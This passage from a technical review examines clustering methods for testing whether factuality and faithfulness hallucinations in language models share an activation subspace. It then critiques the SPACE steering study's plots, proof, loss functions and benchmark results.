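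The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, $6c$ and four copies of $2.4 + 3c$. The value $6c$ follows from the identity above. Its eigenvector assigns $1/\sqrt{6}$ to each factuality vector and $-1/\sqrt{6}$ to each faithfulness vector. Links within a type add nothing because the numbers they connect are equal. Each of the nine links between types adds $c \times (2/\sqrt{6})^2 = 2c/3$, for a total of $6c$. The other four eigenvectors assign different numbers to vectors of the same type, so the strong links within types make their eigenvalues larger.

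To choose the number of groups, researchers often use the eigengap heuristic, which places $k$ just before the largest jump in the sorted eigenvalues.

| Affinity across types, $c$ | Degree | Distinct eigenvalues | First gap | Second gap | Groups by largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0, 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0, 0.6, 2.7 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 0, 1.8, 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1 |
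| 0.7 | 3.7 | 0, 4.2, 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 1 |

At $c = 0.1$ the heuristic gives two groups, which match the two types. At $c = 0.7$ it gives one group. It also gives one group at $c = 0.3$, even though vectors of the same type are still far more similar to each other than to the rest. For two groups of $n$ items each, with affinity $w$ inside the groups and $c$ between them, the distinct eigenvalues are 0, $2nc$ and $n(w + c)$. The second gap is larger than the first only if $w > 3c$. With $w = 0.8$, the heuristic therefore switches from two groups to one at $c \approx 0.27$, although the vectors do not change abruptly there.

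The second eigenvector is the same for every $c$ between 0 and 0.8, so a researcher who sets $k = 2$ in advance will get a perfect split into factuality and faithfulness even at $c = 0.7$. Researchers analyzing the same matrix could therefore report either a single shared group or two separate types.

However, the split tolerates less noise as $c$ increases. Von Luxburg uses the Davis–Kahan theorem, which bounds the error in the leading eigenvectors by the size of the noise divided by the gap between their eigenvalues and the rest. At $c = 0.1$ the gap is 2.1, so noise of size 0.2 can turn the eigenvectors by up to about 5°. At $c = 0.7$ the gap is 0.3 and the same noise can turn them by up to about 42°, so the split could easily be wrong for several of the six vectors.

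As an example, von Luxburg draws 200 points from four bell-shaped distributions on a line and links each point to its ten nearest neighbours. When the distributions are narrow, the first four eigenvalues are close to 0 and a clear gap separates them from the fifth. The gap shrinks as she widens the distributions, and in the widest case the eigenvalues rise evenly with no gap. *An Automated Spectral Clustering for Multi-scale Data* (2019) adds that the heuristic fails when groups differ in scale, which could easily happen if one type of hallucination changes the activations much more than the other.

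A graded measure avoids the sudden switch. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe one that other researchers use to estimate how many different meanings a model gives when it answers the same question several times. It sums $\max(0, 1 - \lambda_j)$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the normalised Laplacian. Those researchers apply it to similarities between answers, but the formula works for any affinity matrix. For the six difference vectors it gives 2 at $c = 0$, 1.7 at $c = 0.1$, 1.3 at $c = 0.3$ and 1 at $c = 0.7$. Reporting this sum, or just the eigenvalues, gives readers much more information than reporting only the number of clusters.

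### How the choice of affinity changes the groups

The example took the affinities as given. In practice the researcher has to compute them from the vectors, and different formulas group different things.

Ng and colleagues use the Gaussian affinity, $\exp(-\lVert d_i - d_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which falls as the distance between two vectors grows, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. With $\sigma = 1$, identical vectors have affinity 1, perpendicular unit vectors 0.37, and opposite unit vectors 0.14. A unit vector and a vector three times as long in the same direction also have affinity 0.14. Clustering with this affinity therefore groups vectors that are near each other, and may put a large error and a small error along the same direction in different groups.

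The absolute cosine, $|d_i \cdot d_j| / (\lVert d_i \rVert \lVert d_j \rVert)$, ignores length and sign. It is 1 for vectors along the same line, whichever way they point, and 0 for perpendicular ones. This suits directions from SVD, whose signs are arbitrary, but the sign of a difference vector matters. Two types of hallucination might have difference vectors that point in opposite directions if both types depend on the balance between memory and prompt. The absolute cosine would then put them in one group, even though a shift that reduces one type would increase the other. Setting negative cosines to zero instead keeps the two types apart.

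Like the overlap score, the absolute cosine has a higher chance level when activations vary in few dimensions. Suppose the difference vectors of two unrelated types all lie in the same five high-variance dimensions, where the absolute cosine of two random directions averages 0.375. If vectors of the same type still have affinity 0.8, replacing $c$ with this average gives eigenvalues of 0, 2.25 and about 3.5, and the largest gap now indicates one group. Squaring the cosines changes the affinities to 0.64 within a type and 0.2 on average across types. The eigenvalues become 0, 1.2 and 2.52, and the largest gap indicates two groups.

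Von Luxburg warns that spectral clustering can be quite sensitive to the affinity and its parameters, and in 2007 she knew of no systematic study of the effect. She recommends linking each item only to its nearest neighbours as a first choice, because in her experience this is less vulnerable to poor parameter settings. Ng and colleagues choose $\sigma$ automatically by trying many values and keeping the one that gives the tightest clusters. This worked well on their test problems, most of which had visually obvious groups. On difference vectors, the same search would select whichever setting makes the data look most clustered, so any comparison with shuffled or paraphrased data has to repeat the search on that data.

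### Grouping points that lie in a common subspace

Neither distance nor cosine is designed to find a subspace with several dimensions. The vectors $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ both lie in the floor of the toy space from earlier, but they are perpendicular and some distance apart. *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2012) links two points strongly if one helps to reconstruct the other, rather than if they are similar.

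Sparse subspace clustering represents each point as a weighted sum of as few other points as possible. A point in a $d$-dimensional subspace usually needs only $d$ others from that subspace, but usually needs more if they come from outside it. Finding the smallest set is too slow for large datasets, so the method minimises the sum of the absolute weights instead, which also tends to leave most weights at zero. If $C$ is the matrix of weights, the affinity matrix is $W = |C| + |C|^{\top}$. Ordinary spectral clustering on $W$ then finds the groups.

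For example, three points lie in the horizontal plane, $a = (1, 0, 0)$, $b = (0, 1, 0)$ and $p = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and two lie on the vertical line, $q = (0, 0, 1)$ and $r = (0, 0, -1)$. The method writes $p$ as $0.6a + 0.8b$, with no weight on $q$ or $r$. Rearranging this gives $a = 1.67p - 1.33b$ and $b = 1.25p - 0.75a$. Adding the sizes of the weights between $a$ and $b$ gives their link a strength of $1.33 + 0.75 = 2.08$, although their cosine is zero. The method reconstructs $q$ and $r$ only from each other. No links join the plane to the line, so the Laplacian has two eigenvalues equal to 0, one for each.

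Elhamifar and Vidal prove that this works whenever the subspaces are independent, meaning that the dimension of their combined span equals the sum of their dimensions. They also prove it for subspaces that meet only at the origin, if the smallest principal angle between them is large enough given how the points are spread. Two subspaces that share a direction satisfy neither condition, because their smallest principal angle is zero. The method's first guarantees therefore do not cover the case where different kinds of hallucination share a subspace.

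Soltanolkotabi and Candès (2011) later filled part of this gap in *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers*, which showed that the method can group points correctly even when the subspaces intersect. Their result applies to noiseless points spread at random over each subspace. If two planes share one axis, for example, few random points fall near that axis, and the rest lie clearly in one plane or the other. Two such planes that are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap score of 0.5, yet clustering may still separate their points perfectly. So hallucinations could cluster cleanly by type even if the types share a direction.

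Difference vectors always contain noise, so the paper by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues is more useful here. They allow noise about as large as the signal and use approximate rather than exact reconstruction. They measure how close two subspaces are with normalised affinity, which is the square root of the overlap score. They show that points become harder to separate as the affinity or the noise increases, and as the number of points per dimension falls. With fewer than one point per dimension, no method can recover the subspace. They prove guarantees for the reconstruction step but not for the spectral clustering step.

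In practice, there can be too few points per dimension. In Liu and colleagues' data, Llama-3.2-Vision gave at most about 160 hallucinated answers, spread over about 32 directions. That is at most about five points per dimension for a single type, before setting any aside for testing.

### Other methods that researchers call spectral

Many methods are called "spectral" because they compute eigenvalues, but most of them do not cluster anything. *HARP* (2025) describes two hallucination detectors that could be confused with spectral clustering. EigenScore uses the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix to measure how much a model's answers agree in meaning, and HaloScope applies SVD to unlabelled activations to find important directions. Ali and colleagues' Spectral Representation Filtering does not cluster either.

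Spectral clustering groups items using the eigenvectors of a graph Laplacian, which has one row for each item, so each eigenvector gives a value to every item. A subspace can be found from the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix, which are directions in the activation space because the matrix has one row for each number in an activation.

Suppose that the six difference vectors have length one and that the affinities are their cosines. At $c = 0.1$, the uncentred covariance matrix has one direction with 48% of the variance, one with 38%, and four with about 3% each. SVD finds the right plane, which the first two directions span, but neither direction corresponds to factuality or faithfulness alone. The first is the sum of all six vectors, and the second is the sum of the factuality vectors minus the sum of the faithfulness vectors, so each combines both types in equal measure.

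Von Luxburg advises against clustering with the eigenvectors of the affinity matrix $W$ instead of the Laplacian's, because those with the largest eigenvalues may all come from the same group. Suppose the six vectors at $c = 0.1$ are joined by a separate pair that has affinity 0.8 between its members and no links to the six. The two largest eigenvalues of $W$ are 1.9 and 1.3, and both come from the six. The pair's largest eigenvalue is 0.8, so a researcher who takes the top two eigenvectors will miss the pair. The Laplacian has one eigenvalue of 0 for the six and another for the pair, so the eigenvectors for these two eigenvalues separate the groups.

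HDBSCAN groups points by density, without using eigenvectors. It joins points through regions where they lie close together, keeps the groups that persist as the required density rises, and leaves isolated points ungrouped. The researcher sets a minimum group size instead of the number of groups. *One SPACE to Rule Them All* uses HDBSCAN for its clustering step, although the term "spectral clustering" appears in its abstract. HDBSCAN can find curved groups as well as the compact ones that k-means can find. But with its usual distance measure, it doesn't join two perpendicular vectors just because they lie in the same plane. It also has no Laplacian whose eigenvalues could show how close two groups are to merging.

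Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for subspaces without grouping items first. They rotate the activation space and divide it into perpendicular blocks, adjusting the rotation until each activation lies as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within every block. They also merge blocks that carry too much information about each other. In early trials, Euclidean distance worked better than cosine similarity.

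Huang and Hahn tested the method on GPT-2 Small, a small language model in which earlier researchers had traced how the model performs certain tasks. They replaced the activations in one block at a time and measured how strongly the effect on the output was concentrated in a few blocks. On a scale where higher means more concentrated, their method averaged 0.71, against 0.21 for a random rotation. Clustering the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many directions with few active at once, gave 0.56. The method makes all blocks perpendicular, so no two can overlap, and a shared hallucination signal could only appear as one block that affects both types of hallucination.

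### What a mixed cluster can mean

Clustering assigns each item to one group, though HDBSCAN can leave some items unassigned. A difference vector that lies partly along a factuality direction and partly along a shared one still gets a single label. Researchers can't calculate the angle between two subspaces from these labels, so they have to compute the principal angles from the vectors themselves.

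The memberships can show whether factuality and faithfulness vectors mix. If the two types often fall into the same cluster, they may share directions. But Soltanolkotabi and colleagues' analysis implies that high noise or too few points could also mix them. A bad choice of $k$ could do the same. With $k = 3$, k-means might split one type in two and put stray vectors of the other type in the smaller half.

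A cluster can also mix the types because its difference vectors share a direction unrelated to hallucination. The absolute cosine and Elhamifar and Vidal's affinities ignore the sign of a difference vector, as does SVD without centring, so they give the same result whichever answer in a pair is false. A cluster may therefore contain both types because the two answers in each pair differ in length, or because one hedges and the other doesn't.

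Scores that measure how compact and well separated the clusters are do not show whether the clusters are meaningful. Chen and colleagues point out that the silhouette coefficient, a popular score of this kind, can be high for meaningless groups. To judge whether the groups are meaningful, the researcher needs information that the clustering did not use.

### Testing the clusters

The most informative test uses the truth labels again. The researcher sets some of the pairs aside before clustering, then averages the factuality vectors in each mixed cluster to get a direction. Next, the researcher assigns the held-out faithfulness pairs to clusters and checks how often the hallucinated answer lies further along the cluster's direction than the truthful one. The researcher then repeats the test with the two types swapped, and also within each type.

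If the direction works for both types, the cluster contains a common signal related to falsehood. If each type's direction works only for its own pairs, the cluster has merged two different signals. If no direction works, noise or wording probably formed the cluster. A success rate well below 50% means that the types lie along the same line in opposite directions. A direction with no relation to truth succeeds in about half of the pairs, give or take 6 percentage points with 80 independent pairs, so a 55% success rate would not be evidence that a direction is related to truth.

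How the researcher assigns held-out pairs to clusters can inflate the success rate. With a Gaussian affinity, or with negative cosines set to zero, the sign of a pair's difference vector affects which cluster the pair joins, and that sign depends on which answer is false. Pairs that point the wrong way tend to join another cluster, which raises the success rate in the original one. Assigning pairs by absolute cosine avoids this because a pair joins the same cluster whichever answer is false.

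Stability is easier to test but is weaker evidence. Researchers often repeat k-means with different random starting centres, or seeds. If the groups are clear in the eigenvector coordinates, k-means will find them from almost any start, and Ng and colleagues got identical results from random starts and from a single carefully chosen one. Disagreement between seeds therefore suggests that the groups are not clear, but agreement shows only that the last step of the algorithm is stable. A more demanding test is to draw new samples of the pairs and vary $\sigma$, $k$ and the affinity formula. Researchers can compare the resulting groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of items that two groupings both put together or both separate, and corrects for chance. The index is 1 for identical groupings and has an expected value of 0 for unrelated ones.

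Chen and colleagues show how far two reasonable methods can disagree on the same task. They ranked questions from QASC, a science test, by how uncertain Qwen2.5-32B's answers were. One method grouped sampled answers by meaning, and the other used the Laplacian eigenvalues of the similarities between them. Only about a quarter of the 10% of questions that one method ranked as most uncertain were also in the other method's top 10%. These shared questions made up 13% of all the questions on either list.

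The same index can compare the clusters with labels for type, dataset, answer length and format. If the clusters match the datasets better than the types, they may reflect differences in how the datasets' questions are worded. This comparison is impossible when all factuality pairs come from one dataset and all faithfulness pairs from another, because the type and dataset labels then divide the pairs identically. Each type needs at least two datasets, preferably in matching formats, such as short answers and summaries for both. If the clusters then separate short answers from summaries and mix the types within each, the mixing comes from the format. If the types still share a cluster when each format is analysed separately, and a direction learned from one type also identifies the other's false answers, a shared signal is the more likely explanation.

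## The SPACE study: its pipeline, its proof and its results

Methods that make a language model more factual often make it less faithful, and Wang and colleagues wanted a single edit that would improve both. They use plots of activations and a mathematical proof to argue that factuality and faithfulness hallucinations share a subspace. Their method, SPACE, looks for attention heads and directions common to both types and adds those directions to the activations while the model runs.

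The formulas and results below come from the first preprint, and the criticisms apply to that version. The NeurIPS version, *One SPACE to Rule Them All*, has an identical abstract. The preprint came without code, so where a formula is ambiguous, readers can't check what Wang and colleagues ran.

### Activations during fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues further trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on two datasets. They used TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, for factuality and the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) for faithfulness. The PDTB is a collection of newspaper articles in which annotators marked how statements relate to each other, for example as cause and effect. In each round of training, they collected activations from every layer and plotted them with principal component analysis (PCA), which projects centred data onto the directions of highest variance.

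In some plots, the activations for the two datasets formed separate clouds (a "disjoint" pattern). In others, the clouds overlapped (an "interwoven" pattern). As training on the factual dataset continued, the proportion of disjoint patterns rose and the proportion of interwoven ones fell. The SPACE study interprets this as the two subspaces moving apart during training, and proposes steering the model towards the region where they intersect.

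These plots show where the clouds lie, not the directions along which they vary. Suppose the TruthfulQA activations in a toy model are $(5, 1, 0)$ and $(5, -1, 0)$, and the PDTB activations are $(-5, 1, 0)$ and $(-5, -1, 0)$. The clouds are far apart, yet both vary along the same axis. If the activations were instead $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, -1, 0)$ for one dataset and $(0, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 0, -1)$ for the other, the clouds would have the same centre but vary along perpendicular axes. Whether a plot looks disjoint or interwoven therefore doesn't determine whether the datasets share a subspace.

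The plots also compare one dataset with the other, not hallucinated answers with truthful ones. TruthfulQA consists of short general questions and PDTB of news text, and PCA will pick up such large differences first. The growing separation may only mean that the model was learning to distinguish the two formats. Wang and colleagues give no numerical rule for calling a plot disjoint or interwoven. If the proportions count layers, reclassifying one of the model's 16 layers changes them by about 6 percentage points, so a few borderline plots could produce much of the trend.

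### The proof

Wang and colleagues go on to offer a proof that an overlap between the two subspaces "necessarily exists in LLMs". They define a factuality set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{fact}}$ and a faithfulness set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{faith}}$ in the activation space. Both are non-empty, closed (they contain their boundaries) and convex (they contain the straight line between any two of their points). The proof also needs an assumption about mixtures. For every $v$ in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{fact}}$, every $u$ in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{faith}}$ and every $\lambda$ from 0 to 1,

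$$w = \lambda v + (1-\lambda)u \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{fact}} \cap \mathcal{F}_{\text{faith}}$$

They then suppose that the sets share no point. By the Hahn–Banach separation theorem, a flat boundary would lie between them. A mixture of $v$ and $u$ would have to belong to both sets and so lie on both sides of the boundary, which is impossible, so they conclude that the sets intersect.

The proof assumes this conclusion. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the midpoint of any $v$ and any $u$ lies in both sets, so the sets intersect. With $\lambda = 1$, the mixture is $v$ itself, so every point of the factuality set also belongs to the faithfulness set. With $\lambda = 0$, the reverse holds, so the two sets are identical.

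Excluding the weights 0 and 1 would not help, because the remaining mixtures all lie in the faithfulness set and approach $v$ as $\lambda$ approaches 1. That set is closed, so it also contains $v$.

The proof also has a slip in its last step. Wang and colleagues choose a small $\lambda$ and note that $w$ then lies nearer the boundary than $u$ does, which is not a contradiction. If the boundary is at 0, $v$ at $-1$ and $u$ at 2, then $\lambda = 0.1$ puts the mixture at 1.7, well inside the faithfulness side. The contradiction requires a large $\lambda$, such as 0.9, which puts the mixture at $-0.7$. This is easy to fix, but the corrected proof still rests on the same assumption.

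Identical sets of factual and faithful activations would also be hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. An answer copied from an outdated passage is faithful but not factual, and Wang and colleagues built SPACE because improving one property can damage the other. The proof uses no fact about transformers, so the same assumption would make any two properties coincide, such as politeness and correct spelling.

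The SPACE preprint assumes "the preservation of both factuality and faithfulness properties under linear interpolation". Researchers could test this by mixing activations from a factual answer and a faithful one, letting the model continue from the mixture, and checking whether the output is both factual and faithful. The preprint reports no such experiment.

Any two linear subspaces have a non-empty intersection, because every linear subspace contains the zero vector. SPACE works with attention heads. In a head whose vectors have 128 numbers, two random 10-dimensional subspaces almost certainly share nothing else, and two subspaces are guaranteed to share a line only if their dimensions add up to at least 129. An overlap score would therefore be informative if it were well above chance, which is about 0.08 for two 10-dimensional subspaces in such a head. Wang and colleagues report neither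 an overlap score nor principal angles.

### Choosing the attention heads

SPACE needs questions that have both a non-hallucinated and a hallucinated answer. For both datasets, Wang and colleagues put an instruction before each question to elicit the exact answer tokens, run the model once with each answer, and collect the activations. The model reads false answers instead of producing them, as with the ready-made captions in Ali, Zoabi and Wolf's experiments.

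Wang and colleagues say they divide the activations by attention head, but the vector in their formula is the residual stream after the attention block has added its output. Cutting this vector into equal pieces doesn't recover the heads, because a matrix has already spread each head's contribution across the whole vector. LLaMA2-7B has 32 heads per layer, so the first 128 numbers of its residual stream contain contributions from all 32 and from every earlier layer. ITI, an older method that also edits attention heads, takes the vectors before that matrix is applied. Wang and colleagues may have done the same and written the formula imprecisely. If not, the "heads" in their results are arbitrary slices of the residual stream.

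The SPACE study trains several probes for each head with a contrastive loss. A function $f$ turns each activation into features, and the score for a pair of activations is $\sigma(f(x_i) \cdot f(x_j))$, where the sigmoid $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training raises the score of pairs labelled true and lowers the score of the others.

Wang and colleagues want the probes $\theta_1, \theta_2, \ldots$ to be perpendicular, so that each captures something different. They add this term to the loss:

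$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j<i} \sigma(\theta_i \cdot \theta_j)$$

But this term is smallest when the probes point in opposite directions, not when they are perpendicular. Two probes of length one contribute 0.73 if they point the same way, 0.50 if they are perpendicular and 0.27 if they are opposed. Since training lowers the loss, the term pushes probes past perpendicular and towards opposition. Opposed probes span a single dimension and measure the same thing with the sign reversed.

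Three probes of length one give a total of 1.50 when they are mutually perpendicular, but only 1.13 when they lie in one plane at 120° to each other. So the term favours fewer dimensions, although it was meant to spread the probes over more. Squaring the dot product would solve the problem, because a square is smallest at zero.

Wang and colleagues make this problem worse by increasing the term's weight when its gradient is large. For two probes of fixed length, the sigmoid is steepest when their dot product is zero, so the weight peaks when the probes are perpendicular, and the term pushes them away from this intended arrangement. The contrastive loss may counteract this push. The angles between the trained probes would show which effect was stronger, but the preprint does not report them.

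SPACE then ranks the heads by probe accuracy and keeps those in the top $k$ for both factuality and faithfulness. LLaMA2-7B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 100 would share about 10. The real lists could share more simply because some layers carry more information about almost everything. Wang and colleagues plot the probes' accuracies and point out that some heads score highly on both datasets. This is evidence of a shared location, the weakest meaning of "shared". Wang and colleagues do not test whether a probe trained on one dataset works on the other.

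### From clusters to a direction

Wang and colleagues next cluster the factuality embeddings and the faithfulness embeddings separately, using the density-based method HDBSCAN. Because HDBSCAN is not spectral clustering, SPACE's results cannot show that spectral clustering finds a shared subspace.

The SPACE study uses the clusters to define a set $P$ of positive samples. An embedding belongs to $P$ if it lies in both factuality cluster $i$ and faithfulness cluster $j$, for all $i$ and $j$. All remaining embeddings form the negative set $N$. Taken literally, this definition makes $P$ empty, because the factuality clusters contain only TruthfulQA examples and the faithfulness clusters contain only PDTB examples. The condition "for all $i, j$" would also make $P$ empty whenever either dataset has two or more clusters, because HDBSCAN places each example in at most one cluster.

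Another step could fix the definition. For example, a TruthfulQA embedding might count as belonging to a PDTB cluster if it lies close enough to that cluster's points, or Wang and colleagues might have clustered the pooled data and kept the clusters that contain points from both datasets. The preprint describes neither method, and the two would generally give different positive sets and directions.

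Suppose that some such step gives a non-empty $P$. SPACE then averages the features $f(x)$ over each set, which gives $\bar{f}_P$ for the positive samples and $\bar{f}_N$ for the negative ones, and takes the difference:

$$\mathbf{d} = \bar{f}_P - \bar{f}_N$$

The direction $\mathbf{d}$ runs from embeddings outside the overlap to embeddings inside it. Neither set is defined by whether an answer was hallucinated. Suppose that $f$ gives two features, one for truth and one for the length of the answer, and that only long answers look alike in the two datasets. If long and short answers are equally likely to be true, $\mathbf{d}$ points purely along length, and adding it would make the model's answers longer but no truer. The truth labels influence the choice of heads and the training of $f$, so $\mathbf{d}$ may still carry some information about truth, but this step does not ensure it.

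The last training stage is supposed to refine the direction with "hard" negatives, the negative samples closest to a given positive one. But its formula uses the largest distance to a negative sample, which selects the farthest one. The formula also pulls the positive samples towards $\mathbf{d}$ as if it were a position, although $\mathbf{d}$ is the difference between two positions. For example, if the positive samples are centred at $(10, 0)$ and the negative ones at $(8, 0)$, then $\mathbf{d} = (2, 0)$, and moving the positive samples towards $(2, 0)$ takes them through the negative ones.

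SPACE finally adds the learned direction $\theta_l^h$ for each selected head $h$ to the output of layer $l$:

$$x^{l+1} = \mathrm{Norm}_2\Big(x^{l+\frac{1}{2}} + \mathrm{FFN}(x^{l+\frac{1}{2}}) + \alpha\sum_{h} s_l^h\,\theta_l^h\Big)$$

Here $s_l^h$ is the standard deviation of the collected activations along the direction, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. Both numbers are fixed before the model receives a prompt, although Wang and colleagues call the editing dynamic. In their appendix, they describe the edit as adding a constant vector at each layer. Even if the two types of hallucination shared five dimensions at some layer, the edit would move the activations there along a single line.

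### The benchmark results

Wang and colleagues trained SPACE on 20% of each dataset and kept the rest for evaluation. On TruthfulQA, their main measure is True\*Info, the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. A model that always replied "I have no comment" would be truthful but uninformative. Two LLaMA-2-7B models fine-tuned for the purpose judged the answers. The PDTB score is the product of three accuracies on questions about the relations between events in a passage.

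The SPACE study compared SPACE with ordinary fine-tuning on each dataset and with several editing and decoding methods. Context-aware decoding (CAD) favours words that the context makes more likely, which should make answers more faithful to it. DoLa compares the predictions of different layers to make answers more factual, and TruthX and ITI edit activations for the same purpose.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B-Chat: PDTB | LLaMA2-7B-Chat: True\*Info | Qwen2-7B-Instruct: PDTB | Qwen2-7B-Instruct: True\*Info | DeepSeek-LLM-7B: PDTB | DeepSeek-LLM-7B: True\*Info |
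|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17.4 | 57.6 | 26.5 | 54.8 | 15.1 | 59.5 |
| Fine-tuned on PDTB | 23.7 | 46.1 | 27.8 | 46.1 | 20.1 | 46.8 |
| Fine-tuned on TruthfulQA | 12.7 | 62.5 | 15.2 | 64.6 | 3.5 | 64.3 |
| CAD | 20.0 | 54.2 | 33.2 | 50.8 | 15.6 | 49.3 |
| DoLa | 15.9 | 59.2 | 15.0 | 61.3 | 10.1 | 60.1 |
| ITI | 14.8 | 59.9 | 17.3 | 56.2 | 15.7 | 62.9 |
| TruthX | 5.8 | 63.6 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
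| SPACE | 26.1 | 67.1 | 44.6 | 75.8 | 23.0 | 71.9 |

SPACE has the highest score in every column. On LLaMA2 it raises the PDTB score by half, from 17.4 to 26.1, while TruthX cuts it to a third. The gains are largest on Qwen2, where SPACE adds 18.1 points on PDTB and 21.0 on True\*Info. Fine-tuning Qwen2 on PDTB itself adds only 1.3 points. The much larger gain from a constant shift is surprising, and an independent replication would be valuable.

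The fine-tuning rows give the most consistent evidence of a trade-off between the two benchmarks. In all three models, training on either dataset raises the score on that dataset and lowers the score on the other. TruthX's drop on PDTB is also consistent with work by Bi, Liu and colleagues, who independently found that TruthX made models much less likely to follow the prompt on altered-fact questions.

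The loss from CAD is less clear. On DeepSeek, True\*Info fell by 10 points because informativeness dropped from 84.8% to 70.5%, while the percentage of truthful answers barely changed (70.1% to 70.0%). LLaMA2's answers became slightly more truthful with CAD, rising from 66.9% to 69.0%. CAD did reduce accuracy in all three models on MC1, a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA where the model has to give the correct answer the highest probability. LLaMA2 dropped from 33.9% to 22.0%. But TruthfulQA questions come without a supporting document, so CAD has little context to work with, and the losses may be due more to this mismatch than to a conflict between factuality and faithfulness.

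Informativeness also accounts for much of SPACE's gain on LLaMA2. The proportion of truthful answers rose from 66.9% to 71.2%, and the proportion of informative ones from 86.1% to 94.2%. TruthX reached 70.8% for truthfulness, which is only two or three fewer truthful answers than SPACE on about 650 test questions. On Qwen2 and DeepSeek, truthfulness rose by 12.0 and 9.3 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

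Wang and colleagues also applied SPACE to three other models, without comparing it with other methods. The PDTB score rose by 2.1 points on Alpaca2-7B, 2.1 on Llama-3-Chinese-8B and 2.4 on MiniCPM-1B, and True\*Info rose by 6.8, 7.3 and 3.0 points respectively. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method works regardless of architecture. Every score improved, but MC1 accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (about three questions) to 1.6 points, compared with 13 to 19 in the three main models.

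It's hard to say how precise these comparisons are. In the NeurIPS checklist, Wang and colleagues answered "yes" to the question about error bars, but their tables contain none. They describe the reported numbers as the best results from published work, supplemented by their own experiments, so some baselines may come from different test questions, prompts or judges. The DoLa baseline for DeepSeek looks wrong. DoLa leaves truthfulness at about 70% but reduces the probability the model gives to true multiple-choice answers from 55.7% to 7.5%. A fault in the implementation or scoring seems more likely than a real effect of that size.

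The choice of $k$ and $\alpha$ may have raised SPACE's own scores too. SPACE performs best at intermediate values of both, and Wang and colleagues mention no separate data for choosing them. If they picked the values that did best on the evaluation questions, the reported scores are somewhat too high.

### Whether PDTB measures faithfulness

The passage determines the right answer to a PDTB question, so a wrong answer misrepresents the user's text and is a faithfulness error in the broad sense. But a model can answer wrongly because it doesn't understand how two events relate, even if it relies only on the passage. This is a failure of reading comprehension, which differs from inventing a detail in a summary or overriding a document with remembered facts. PDTB contains no deliberate conflict between passage and memory, so its results can't be used to distinguish these failures. The altered-fact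 questions would have tested more directly whether the model follows the text.

The overall score adds to the difficulty because it is the product of three parts: targeted accuracy, which concerns relations that hold in the passage; counterfactual accuracy, which concerns relations that don't; and consistency, which measures whether the answers fit together logically. The table gives the three parts for LLaMA2.

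| Method | Targeted | Counterfactual | Average of the two | Consistency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.3 | 27.1 | 53.2 | 81.2 | 17.4 |
| CAD | 70.5 | 35.4 | 53.0 | 80.1 | 20.0 |
| TruthX | 75.6 | 9.6 | 42.6 | 80.2 | 5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on PDTB | 81.5 | 34.9 | 58.2 | 83.2 | 23.7 |
| SPACE | 82.3 | 35.5 | 58.9 | 89.2 | 26.1 |

If the correct answer is "yes" to targeted questions and "no" to counterfactual ones, as their names suggest, the unedited LLaMA2 answers "yes" far too often. Qwen2 and DeepSeek have the opposite bias, with counterfactual accuracies above 80% and targeted accuracies of 38.0% and 21.2%. Because the overall score is a product, this imbalance lowers it heavily. If LLaMA2 had scored its average accuracy of 53.2% on both kinds of question, with the same consistency, its overall score would have been 23.0 instead of 17.4.

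CAD's apparent gain in faithfulness on LLaMA2 is of this kind, because its targeted accuracy fell by about as much as its counterfactual accuracy rose, and the average did not improve. SPACE raised both accuracies in all three models. A change in how often the model says "yes" would have raised one and lowered the other. So SPACE seems to have made the models better at these questions, though on LLaMA2 its average accuracy was less than a point above that of fine-tuning on PDTB.

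### What a joint gain implies about geometry

An edit can improve both factuality and faithfulness without using anything they share. So even if SPACE improves both, that doesn't show that the gain comes from a shared subspace, which is Wang and colleagues' explanation. For example, if factuality improves along $(1, 0, 0)$ and faithfulness along $(0, 1, 0)$, adding $(1, 1, 0)$ improves both, although the two directions are perpendicular. This is even easier for SPACE because it edits many heads at once, and some could help with factuality and others with faithfulness.

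A general change in how the model answers could also improve scores on both benchmarks. An edit that makes the model attend more to the question or give a definite answer would raise informativeness on TruthfulQA and perhaps consistency on PDTB. SPACE raised both measures in all three main models.

The ITI results give some idea of how a factuality direction affects faithfulness. ITI raised True\*Info in all three models. On PDTB it lowered LLaMA2's score by 2.6 points and Qwen2's by 9.2, and raised DeepSeek's by 0.6. If the main factuality direction were also a faithfulness direction with the same sign, the PDTB scores should have risen more consistently. These results don't rule out a shared direction in the heads that SPACE selects, since ITI chooses its heads for factuality alone. ITI also improved both scores on DeepSeek without looking for a shared subspace, so SPACE is not the only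 method in the table to do so, contrary to what Wang and colleagues say.

In its ablations, the SPACE study replaced several parts of its method, one at a time. Performance fell when it replaced the correct answer tokens with random ones, and fell further when it removed the contrastive and orthogonality losses. The probes are trained only on these two losses, so if the study removed both at once, the probes were untrained and the drop doesn't show whether the orthogonality term helps.

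Replacing the learned directions with random vectors also made the results significantly worse, so the choice of direction matters. But random vectors are a weak baseline, for the same reason that flat noise was for the measured spectra. Reversing the edit made performance collapse, which shows that the sign matters, but the sum of two perpendicular directions would behave the same way.

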